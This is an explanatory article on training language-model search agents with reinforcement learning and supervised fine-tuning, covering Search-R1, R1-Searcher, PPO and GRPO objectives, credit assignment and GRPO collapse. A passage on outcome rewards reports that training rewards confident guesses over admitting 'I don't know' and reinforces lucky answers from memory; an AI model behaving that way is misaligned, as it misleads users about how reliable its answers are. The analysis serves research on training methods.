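# Training language models to search: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and the dispute over which generalises better

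## What does it mean to train a language model to search?

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine while it works on a question, read the results, and then search again or answer. Training a model to search means changing its weights so that it searches when it lacks a fact, words its queries so that the engine finds something useful, and stops when it has enough information. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example searches, and reinforcement learning (RL), which lets the model attempt questions on its own and makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. Since March 2025 many groups have used RL with a reward for the correct final answer, and they often claim that RL generalises better than SFT, meaning that the model does better on questions unlike those in its training.

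### From one retrieval to a search loop

Without a search engine, a language model answers using the information its weights retain from its training text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the common problems with this: the model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, it makes up facts, and it has no access to live or specialised information.

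The older remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In its one-shot form, a program sends the user's question to a retriever and pastes the few best-matching passages next to the question before the model writes anything, so the model does not choose the query. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Self-RAG* that such systems fetch a fixed number of passages whether or not the question needs them, and that irrelevant passages can make the answer worse.

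One-shot retrieval is particularly weak on multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. For example, the answer to "Who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded?" is James Madison, but finding it requires the founding year, 1812, which is not in the question. A retriever given only the question can easily find a page about Citibank, but it is unlikely to return one about American politics in 1812.

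*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with and without one-shot RAG, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Retrieval helped much more on Natural Questions, where one passage usually holds the answer, than on two multi-hop sets. It raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 13.4% to 34.9%. On the multi-hop sets, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 5.8% on MuSiQue and fell slightly, from 25.0% to 23.5%, on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

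A search agent avoids the problem by writing its own queries, one after another. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the Citibank question. A model trained from Qwen-2.5-7B starts with a plan to find the founding year and then the president. Its first query is "Citibank founding year", and the results give 1812. Its second is "president of the United States in 1812", and from those results it answers James Madison. A model trained from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B first combines both steps in one query, "president of united states citibank founded". The results give the year but no president, so the model searches again with "president united states 1812" and reaches the same answer. The Qwen run is tidier, but both runs get the same score if only the final answer counts.

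The returned text can be hard to use. In a run on the same question in *GrepSeek* (2026), the second query returns an encyclopaedia article on the presidential election of 1812, and the model still has to work out who was president during the election. In a run from *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025), the search for the founding year also returns the name of Samuel Osgood, the bank's first president, who would have been a plausible wrong answer for a system that looked for "president" and "Citibank" in a single passage.

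A simple program connects the model to the search engine. In Jin and colleagues' version, the prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, queries and answer between different pairs of tags. When the model closes a query tag, the program pauses it, sends the query to the search engine, appends the top three passages to the text, and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts an instruction to rethink. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a fixed limit on the number of actions. The whole text, including the reasoning, queries, retrieved passages and answer, is called a trajectory. A trajectory that the model generates itself during training is also called a rollout.

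This set-up turns searching into ordinary text prediction. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a query is a series of tokens. The probability of the opening query tag at a given point determines how likely the model is to search there, and the probability of the answer tag determines how likely it is to stop. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing the next token or action. Both SFT and RL change the probabilities the model gives to tokens.

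Giving an untrained model the loop does not achieve much by itself, at least at this size. Jin and colleagues tested IRCoT, which prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and retrieval without any training. It averaged 23.9% over seven test sets, below the 30.4% of one-shot RAG. Prompting did somewhat better in *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), where another multi-step method, Iter-RetGen, beat one-shot RAG on all four test sets, though only by 0.8 to 2.5 points. After RL training, Jin and colleagues' model averaged 43.1%. Part of that gain may come from familiarity, since the training questions came from two of the seven datasets, but the score also rose on MuSiQue, which was not one of those two, to 19.6%.

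### What each method needs

For SFT, someone has to supply the trajectories. They can come from people, from a stronger model (distillation), or from many automatic attempts, filtered to keep only those with a correct answer (rejection sampling). Training then raises the probability of each token in the example, given the text before it. For an SFT comparison, Song and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct attempt questions from two datasets and kept 4,768 trajectories with good reasoning, 4,268 of which included a search. SFT can also use question-and-answer pairs without any searches. A model learns much less about searching from these, so it matters which kind of SFT a paper is about.

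RL needs questions with checkable answers and a search engine, but no examples of searching. The model attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with the reference, and the training update makes the tokens in higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can be very simple. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, DeepSeek's reasoning models received 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise.

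RL needs fewer examples than supervised fine-tuning but more practice. Song and colleagues used 8,148 questions in their main training stage with 16 rollouts for each, or about 130,000 trajectories, many with several searches. Sending all those queries to a commercial search engine would be slow and expensive, so they trained on a local copy of Wikipedia, cut into 29 million passages. The model also has to be able to answer the questions at least some of the time, because if every rollout for a question fails, none of them stands out as worth repeating.

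### From WebGPT to March 2025

RL for search predates the current wave of work. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search Bing, click a link, scroll, find text in a page, quote a passage and finish. Pre-training does not teach a model the format of these commands, so they collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. They also collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better and trained a reward model to predict them.

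Nakano and colleagues then used the reward model in two ways. First, they trained a model against it with RL, and human judges preferred that model's answers to those of the imitation-only model 58% of the time. Second, they sampled 64 answers from the imitation-only model and picked the one the reward model scored highest, which raised the figure to 68%. Combining the two methods added little, and the best WebGPT model didn't use RL. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and a paragraph-long explanation has no reference answer that a program could compare it with. Human preference was therefore the natural reward, but it was expensive to collect.

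The next well-known systems were supervised. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model insert calls to tools, including a Wikipedia search engine, into ordinary text. They kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict, then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls. This needed only a handful of human examples per tool. But the calls were independent, so the training data contained no chains in which one result leads to the next query. At test time the researchers also allowed at most one call per input, so Toolformer could not have looked up 1812 and then the president. Schick and colleagues ran into the same limit with questions about facts that change over time, which were best answered by getting the date from a calendar tool and then searching with it.

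Asai and colleagues trained a language model to decide when to retrieve documents. They first prompted GPT-4 to label when retrieval would help, whether a retrieved passage was relevant, and whether it supported the text. They trained a smaller critic model on 4,000 to 20,000 labels of each type, then used it to add labels to a training corpus. The final model learned from this corpus, by plain next-token prediction, to produce the labels along with its answers. It retrieves on demand, and it learned when to do so indirectly from GPT-4's labels.

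Work on mathematics and code changed the field. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model it had trained by RL with no SFT beforehand, called R1-Zero. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek skipped SFT because its researchers hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might restrict what the model could discover. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the finished R1 they added a round of SFT on thousands of examples before the RL, which they called a cold start.

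R1-Zero reasoned without looking anything up, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists open-domain question answering among its weak points. Jin and colleagues later measured this kind of weakness by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the R1 manner on their own questions, without a search engine. It averaged 27.6%, less than the same model scored with one-shot RAG before this training.

OpenAI was already applying RL to search by 2 February 2025, when *Introducing deep research* announced a commercial agent that browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report. OpenAI trained the agent by RL on hard browsing tasks. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some of the tasks had known answers and others had grading rubrics, and a second model graded the responses against these answers and rubrics. OpenAI released neither the model's weights nor its training data.

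Three teams published open recipes in March 2025. Song and colleagues, mostly at Renmin University of China, trained R1-Searcher. Jin and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, the University of Massachusetts and Google, trained Search-R1 and described it as an extension of R1-Zero. Chen and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baichuan and several universities, trained ReSearch on 19,938 questions, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. All three teams used short factual questions whose answers a program can check by comparing strings, and none gave the model example trajectories to imitate. Their rewards differed slightly. R1-Searcher, for instance, had a brief first stage on 350 questions that rewarded the model for searching at all, whatever it answered.

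### The test questions

The three teams drew on the same small set of public datasets, as does much of the later literature. The question counts below come from the evaluation by Chen and colleagues, who removed the supporting documents supplied with HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue so that the model had to find the evidence itself.

| Test set | Questions | March 2025 teams that trained on it |
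|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real queries that people typed into Google | Jin and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | None |
| PopQA | Single facts about people and things, many of them obscure | None |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop, written by crowd workers from Wikipedia; 7,405 questions | Song and colleagues; Jin and colleagues |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop, built from Wikipedia and Wikidata; 12,576 questions | Song and colleagues |
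| MuSiQue | Multi-hop, composed by joining single-fact questions; 2,417 questions | Chen and colleagues |
| Bamboogle | Two-hop, written by hand so that a popular search engine could not answer them directly; 125 questions | None |

Papers call a test in-domain if its dataset also supplied training questions, and out-of-domain otherwise, so the label for a given test depends on the model. HotpotQA is in-domain for Search-R1 and out-of-domain for ReSearch, and the reverse is true of MuSiQue. Bamboogle is a popular test of generalisation because it is out-of-domain for all three models, but it has only 125 questions, so a five-point lead amounts to about six more correct answers.

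The questions in all seven sets have short factual answers, and the March teams mostly searched for them in a frozen copy of Wikipedia. Two other tests are closer to open-ended research on the live web. The answers to the questions in BrowseComp, from OpenAI, are very hard to find but easy to check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*, GAIA has 466 real-world tasks. They are set at three levels of difficulty and can require browsing, using other tools and reading images. An agent searching the live web could also find a test's leaked answers, and GAIA's had spread so widely that OpenAI blocked several websites before testing its agent.

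## What does outcome-reward training optimise?

Training with an outcome reward raises the share of a model's attempts that end in the reference answer, while a small penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The quantity that Search-R1's training maximises, as Jin and colleagues define it, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim(\pi_\theta,\,\mathcal{R})}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

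| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ | A question, and the training set it comes from |
| $y$ | A rollout: everything the model writes for the question, plus the passages the search engine returns |
| $\pi_\theta$ | The policy, which is the language model with its current weights $\theta$ |
| $\mathcal{R}$ | The search engine |
| $r(x,y)$ | The reward for the rollout |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over questions and rollouts |
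| $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | The reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training |
| $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | The KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's |
| $\beta$ | The weight of the penalty |

Search-R1 has no learned reward model. A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), gives the reward as 1 if the final answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. The average of these rewards is a success rate, so the first term of the objective is the probability that a single attempt at a training question succeeds. The reasoning and the queries matter only through their effect on that probability.

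The KL penalty is small compared with the reward for a correct answer. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ over the policy's own rollouts, and Search-R1 multiplies it by $\beta = 0.001$. Suppose the trained model writes 500 tokens and gives each one, on average, 1.22 times the probability that the reference model would. The logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2, so the divergence is about 100 and the penalty is about 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

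### The rollout loop

The training program estimates the success rate from complete attempts, or rollouts, which it produces with the search loop described earlier. The model writes until it closes a query or answer tag. After a query, the program inserts the results and the model continues from the longer text. Search-R1 allows four actions per rollout. A query, an answer and a turn that contains neither each count as one action, so a rollout that reaches an answer can include at most three searches. One of Jin and colleagues' sample rollouts uses all four actions to answer the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and ..." The model first searches for the fragrance and learns that it is Britney Spears's. It then searches for her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. Before giving this answer, it also searches for the location of McComb, which Jin and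 colleagues interpret as self-verification. The rollout earns a reward of 1, and would have earned the same reward without the third search.

### Why the search engine needs no gradient

Training changes the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the objective fastest. Nobody can compute a gradient through a search engine, because a slightly different query returns either the same passages or different ones, with nothing in between. RL avoids the problem because it needs only the gradient of the rollout's probability. That probability is a product of two parts:

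$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\times\;\prod_{k}p_{\mathcal{R}}(d_k\mid q_k)$$

Here $I(y_t)$ is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved token, $y_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$, and $d_k$ is the set of passages that the engine returned for query $q_k$. The weights $\theta$ do not appear in the second product. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums, and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ then removes the search engine altogether. The gradient of the expected reward is

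$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y)\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Training raises the probability of each token the model wrote in proportion to the rollout's reward. Good queries become more common because they appear more often in rollouts that earn high rewards. This requires neither access to the search engine's internals nor an explanation of why a query worked.

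The same derivation explains why retrieved tokens are masked. The sum runs only over tokens that the model wrote, so it excludes the retrieved passages. If the loss included them, a correct rollout would also train the model to write the Wikipedia passages it had read, and under PPO or GRPO a wrong rollout could train it to avoid writing them. These passages could contribute a large part of the signal, since Search-R1 allows up to 500 tokens of retrieved content, the same as its limit on the model's response. Chen and colleagues mask retrieved text in ReSearch for a similar reason, to keep it from biasing the policy. Masking removes the passages only from the loss, so the model still reads them in its context before it writes its next token.

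Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the mask. Average exact match over the seven test sets was 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without, and masking was better on every set. Without the mask, Search-R1 loses most of its advantage over one-shot RAG, which scored 30.4%. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with masking and 26.2% without. It did slightly better without masking on two of the seven sets, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, although the paper describes the benefit as consistent.

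### From reward to update: PPO and GRPO

Multiplying by the raw reward gives a gradient that is correct on average but noisy. If the model already answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, another success adds little information, yet it gets the same weight as a rare success on a hard question. PPO and GRPO therefore replace the reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. They differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

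PPO (proximal policy optimization) maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\mathcal{R})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\mathcal{R})}$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. These probabilities can differ because Search-R1 splits each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 256, so the weights have already changed by the second update. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops rising once a good token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value or a bad token's falls below 0.8 times.

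PPO gets its expectation from a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. In general the advantage can mix the actual reward with the critic's later predictions, in proportions set by a parameter $\lambda$. Search-R1 sets $\lambda$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, which removes the mixing. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the advantage is then

$$A_t=r-V(x,y_{<t})$$

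where $V$ is the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts a 0.3 chance of success before the first query, and 0.8 after the passages name Britney Spears. If the rollout succeeds, the first query gets an advantage of 0.7 and the later tokens get about 0.2. If it fails, the first query gets −0.3 and the later tokens about −0.8, so most of the blame falls on what the model did after a good search. This depends on the critic being accurate, and training it costs extra memory and computation.

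GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. The model attempts the same question $G$ times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The objective is otherwise close to PPO's, with the KL penalty in the loss instead of in the reward:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_{i,t})}\sum_{t:\,I(y_{i,t})=1}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\right]$$

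Search-R1 uses groups of five. Suppose that five attempts at the fragrance question go as follows.

| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage of every token it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the fragrance, then for Spears's birthplace; answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Does not search; answers "Houston, Texas" | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Searches for the fragrance, then for Spears's home town; answers "Kentwood, Louisiana", where she grew up | 0 | −0.82 |
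| 4 | Same as attempt 1, with a needless third search before the answer | 1 | +1.22 |
| 5 | Searches for the fragrance, then for Spears's birthplace; answers only "McComb" | 0 | −0.82 |

The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a correct attempt gets (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = +1.22 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49 = −0.82.

### Who gets the credit

GRPO computes one advantage for each attempt and applies it to every token the model wrote in that attempt. The needless search in attempt 4 gets +1.22, the same as the search that found the birthplace. Searching for the fragrance was the right first move in attempts 3 and 5, but it gets −0.82. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and GRPO does not address it within a single rollout.

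Comparing many rollouts partly makes up for this. The fragrance search occurs in four of the five attempts, twice with +1.22 and twice with −0.82. These add up to +0.82 if we ignore differences in length, so the update still makes the search more likely. The needless search occurs only once, in a successful attempt, and is reinforced until other rollouts include attempts that do just as well without it. Even then, training doesn't make it less likely, because it doesn't harm the answer.

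These unfair penalties are common. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted a search step with a negative advantage as probably correct if correct rollouts for the same question had also retrieved all of its documents. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised steps were probably correct in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The measure is indirect, but human annotators judged 89 of 100 steps that met it to be helpful. These penalties were more common in early search rounds, where a good step is more likely to be followed by a mistake.

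Better credit assignment does not reliably produce a better agent. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared plain outcome-reward GRPO with three methods that give separate credit to individual steps, using the same code and 9,000 training questions. Plain GRPO had the highest average score in three of five combinations of model and tool format. One of the three methods, GiGPO, compares steps from different rollouts that started from similar situations. Qwen3-8B wrote much better queries when trained with GiGPO than with plain GRPO, but it searched less and its average score was lower, at 47.2% against 49.5%.

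If all five attempts fail, or all five succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group affects the update only through the small effect of the KL penalty. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group of five contains both successes and failures with probability $1-p^5-(1-p)^5$. That is 94% when $p$ is 0.5, 41% when it is 0.1, and under 10% when it is 0.02. GRPO therefore learns mostly from moderately difficult questions, and hardly ever from those beyond the model's current ability. When one of five attempts at a hard question succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2, because the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.4.

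Zero advantages can also make a failure permanent. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read documents from a fixed pool and answer HotpotQA questions, with a reward of −2 for badly formatted output. By step 50 the model's F1 had risen from 0.252 to 0.430, and 21.1% of its outputs had format errors. That share was 90.5% at step 100 and had reached 100% by step 150. From then on every rollout got −2, so every advantage was zero and training could no longer correct the format. Dou used groups of only two, where identical rewards are especially likely. Zero advantages also do not explain the rise in format errors between steps 50 and 100, when some rollouts still had the right format and the rewards still varied.

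### PPO against GRPO on search

Jin and colleagues trained the same models with both algorithms. GRPO learned faster, because PPO's critic needs time before its predictions are useful. But after many steps GRPO's reward collapsed, while PPO's remained stable. If a run diverged, they went back to the last good checkpoint, so GRPO's scores depend partly on when its reward collapsed. Their follow-up repeated the comparison with a small extra reward for using the tags correctly. The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets, in per cent.

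| Qwen2.5 model | PPO, answer reward only | GRPO, answer reward only | PPO, with format reward | GRPO, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 35.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 47.1 |

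A base model has had only pre-training, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions. With the answer reward alone, GRPO scored higher for four of the six models. PPO's one large lead, 8.1 points on the 7B base model, shrank to 1.4 points with the format reward. The larger gap probably reflects one unstable run more than a general difference between the two algorithms.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also found no overall winner, though it did not include search. It covered more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks, mathematics problems and work in a computer terminal. PPO generally led when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. This is because a critic makes the gradient less noisy, but its errors can bias the gradient when the advantage relies on its later predictions.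 A larger batch reduces the noise but not the bias. On mathematics, GRPO needed 256 rollouts per update to match the version of PPO that relied least on its critic. On the terminal tasks, which take many turns and are closer to search in that respect, it needed 2,048, the largest batch tested.

### Why GRPO collapses

The most detailed diagnosis is by Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They tracked the probability the model gave its own correct rollouts. GRPO is supposed to raise this probability, but it barely moved at first, then fell slowly between about steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients became very large, and training collapsed. They call the effect lazy likelihood displacement, a term that *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement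 Optimization* (2025) had introduced for cases where training lowers the probability of a correct answer or hardly raises it.

Deng and colleagues isolated the effect of a single update on a 3B model at different points in its training. They had the model attempt each question eight times. For each question with both right and wrong attempts, they applied one GRPO update and measured the probability of the correct attempts again. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct attempts less probable for more than half of these questions.

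Their explanation again involves credit assignment. As the model improves, its wrong rollouts increasingly begin the same way as its correct ones. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong rollouts returned the same documents as the first search in a correct rollout. Training the model away from wrong rollouts therefore also makes the text they share with correct ones less probable. Retrieved passages add to the problem because they are unlike the model's own writing and leave it less certain about what to write next. This makes wrong rollouts less probable, and improbable wrong rollouts have an especially strong effect on the update. Each update lowers the model's confidence and makes its wrong rollouts even less probable, so the next update does more damage, until the model writes nonsense. Response length and the number of searches stayed almost constant throughout, so longer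 rollouts were not the cause.

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the total probability of a step in a rollout whose advantage is zero or positive. The penalty applies only to the tokens in that step whose probability fell. A very small penalty delayed the collapse by about 20 training steps, and a larger one prevented it. With LLDS, the 7B base model reached 48.0%, compared with 35.0% for Search-R1 with GRPO. The 35.0% comes from the last checkpoint before a collapse, which means much of the gain comes from being able to train for longer. The improvement over PPO, which was stable and reached 43.1%, is 4.9 points.

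A later paper, *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports a related symptom. Late in training, $\rho_t$, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled, fell towards zero. Clipping does not stop a token with a positive advantage from becoming less probable. Since the token's gradient is proportional to $\rho_t$, the gradient that should restore its probability shrinks as that probability falls. Li, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for tokens that have a positive advantage and have become less probable. Their 3B instruct model averaged 44.2% against Search-R1's published 33.6%, but they also used F1 instead of exact match as the reward, which may account for some of the difference.

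Wu and colleagues found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones through almost all of training. They argue that this drives the model away from well-formed text whose only fault is a wrong answer, with too little pulling it back. In their runs plain GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205 on Qwen2.5-7B. They made three changes:

- They reduced the penalty on a search step according to how many of its documents correct rollouts had also found.
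- They scaled up the positive advantages on final answers to balance the negative ones.
- They put the tag that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, so that training no longer adjusts a token which every rollout shares.

Average F1 rose from 49.2 to 56.7, and training did not collapse. Moving the tag alone let training complete all 205 steps and accounted for nearly half of the gain. The same study also tested Deng and colleagues' remedy, which prevented collapse on two models but did not produce a usable checkpoint on Qwen2.5-3B, where Deng and colleagues had reported large gains. The remedy's effect evidently depends on details of the set-up.

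In each of these diagnoses, penalties for wrong rollouts damage text that the model needs for correct ones, and each remedy protects that text. An earlier result from Jin and colleagues fits this account. On the 7B base model, GRPO scored 35.0% with groups of five, 36.3% with groups of three and 41.0% with groups of one. With one attempt there is nothing to compare, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the reward itself as the weight. A wrong attempt then has a weight of zero, so the update does not push it down directly. Training with groups of one was slower but more stable. All of these remedies keep a reward for the final answer, which suggests that the collapse comes from how GRPO turns rewards into updates rather than from the objective itself.

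### The supervised loss

SFT minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}}\Big[\sum_{t:\,I(y^*_t)=1}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

where $y^*$ is an example trajectory from a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}$. The mask $I$ can leave out retrieved text here too. Each step of training makes the tokens of the example more probable, as the RL update does for a successful rollout. The differences are that someone else usually wrote the text, and that every token has a weight of 1 whatever the outcome. If a model trained by REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, its updates would amount to SFT on its own correct attempts, with new attempts after every update.

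No term in the SFT loss depends on whether the answer is right. Correctness affects training only through the choice of demonstrations, and the two tokens of the answer "James Madison" count no more than any two tokens of the reasoning. The loss also penalises harmless differences. If the example searches for "Citibank founding year", a model that gives more probability to "when was Citibank founded" has a higher loss, even if both queries return the same page. SFT only raises the probability of its examples, so it gives no direct signal about the mistakes the model itself tends to make.

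Demonstrations can show any behaviour their makers care about, including careful queries, admissions of doubt and short searches. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it reinforces good searching only when that makes a correct answer more likely.

In a test by Zhao and colleagues, plain outcome-reward training made an agent's searches more varied but did not improve its individual queries. They ran their trained Qwen3-8B agent on 2,000 questions with known supporting documents. At each step, they also gave the search history to the untrained model and asked it for the next query. The trained agent's queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents, while the untrained model's found 41.7%. Of the trained agent's results, 4.2% overlapped with earlier ones, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model.

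The model can also earn the reward without finding evidence for its answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory in most cases, though another passage may sometimes have contained the fact. In 866 groups of attempts, some answers were right and others wrong, so the update reinforced what may have been lucky guesses, along with the searches that preceded them. Adding the missing documents to the training corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training algorithms.

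Outcome-reward training favours a guess over "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that writes "I don't know" gets 0, the same as for a confident wrong answer, while a model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average.

Outcome reward also doesn't penalise extra searches, as long as the model stays within its budget. In Search-R1, the number of searches grew during training. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from 4 turns to 32, their plain outcome-reward agent went from averaging under two searches to about eight, and its score was about 5% lower.

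## How does the reward shape when the model searches and how it answers?

An outcome reward needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference, and papers on search agents mostly use one of three. Exact match, which Search-R1 uses, gives 1 only for an answer identical to the reference. Cover exact match gives 1 if the answer contains the reference anywhere. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

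$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\times\text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer}+\text{words in the reference}}$$

Take the Bamboogle question "When did the last king from Britain's House of Hanover die?", whose reference answer is "20 June 1837".

| Answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He died on 20 June 1837 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| June 1837 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
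| 20 June 1820 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 29 January 1820 or 20 June 1837 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

When the reference answer is only a date, exact match rejects a full sentence that gives the correct date. Cover exact match accepts an answer that names two different dates, as long as one of them is correct. F1 can give a date with the wrong year as much credit as the correct sentence.

Partial credit can reverse the direction of an update. In the fragrance example, the attempt that answered only "McComb" scored 0 under exact match, for an advantage of −0.82. Under F1 it would score 0.67, for an advantage of +0.29, so the update would reinforce its two good searches instead of discouraging them.

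### Which score to train on

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with each of the three scores as the reward. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's answers that contained the reference answer.

| Score used as the reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover exact match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
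| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended answers, but something else seems to have gone wrong as well. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model trained on exact match scored 29.0% by exact match, 29.0% by cover exact match and 30.0% by F1. Its answers were nearly always either identical to the reference or completely wrong, so unusual wording does not explain the low score. On HotpotQA, it came within about three points of the models trained on cover exact match and F1. A wrong answer earned −1 under exact match and cover exact match but never less than 0 under F1. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because cover exact match used the same −1 and worked well.

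Exact match can work as a training reward. Search-R1 used it, and its 7B base model reached 38.2% exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA, nine points above Song and colleagues' model trained with the same reward, even though only their model had trained on questions from that dataset. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different algorithms and different copies of Wikipedia.

### Rewarding the search first

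R1-Searcher's main run used F1 only in its second stage. In the first stage, a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the correct format, whatever it answered. In the second stage, the reward was the F1 of the answer, minus 2 if the format was wrong, and searching earned nothing by itself. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore scored −1, less than a wrong answer in the right format.

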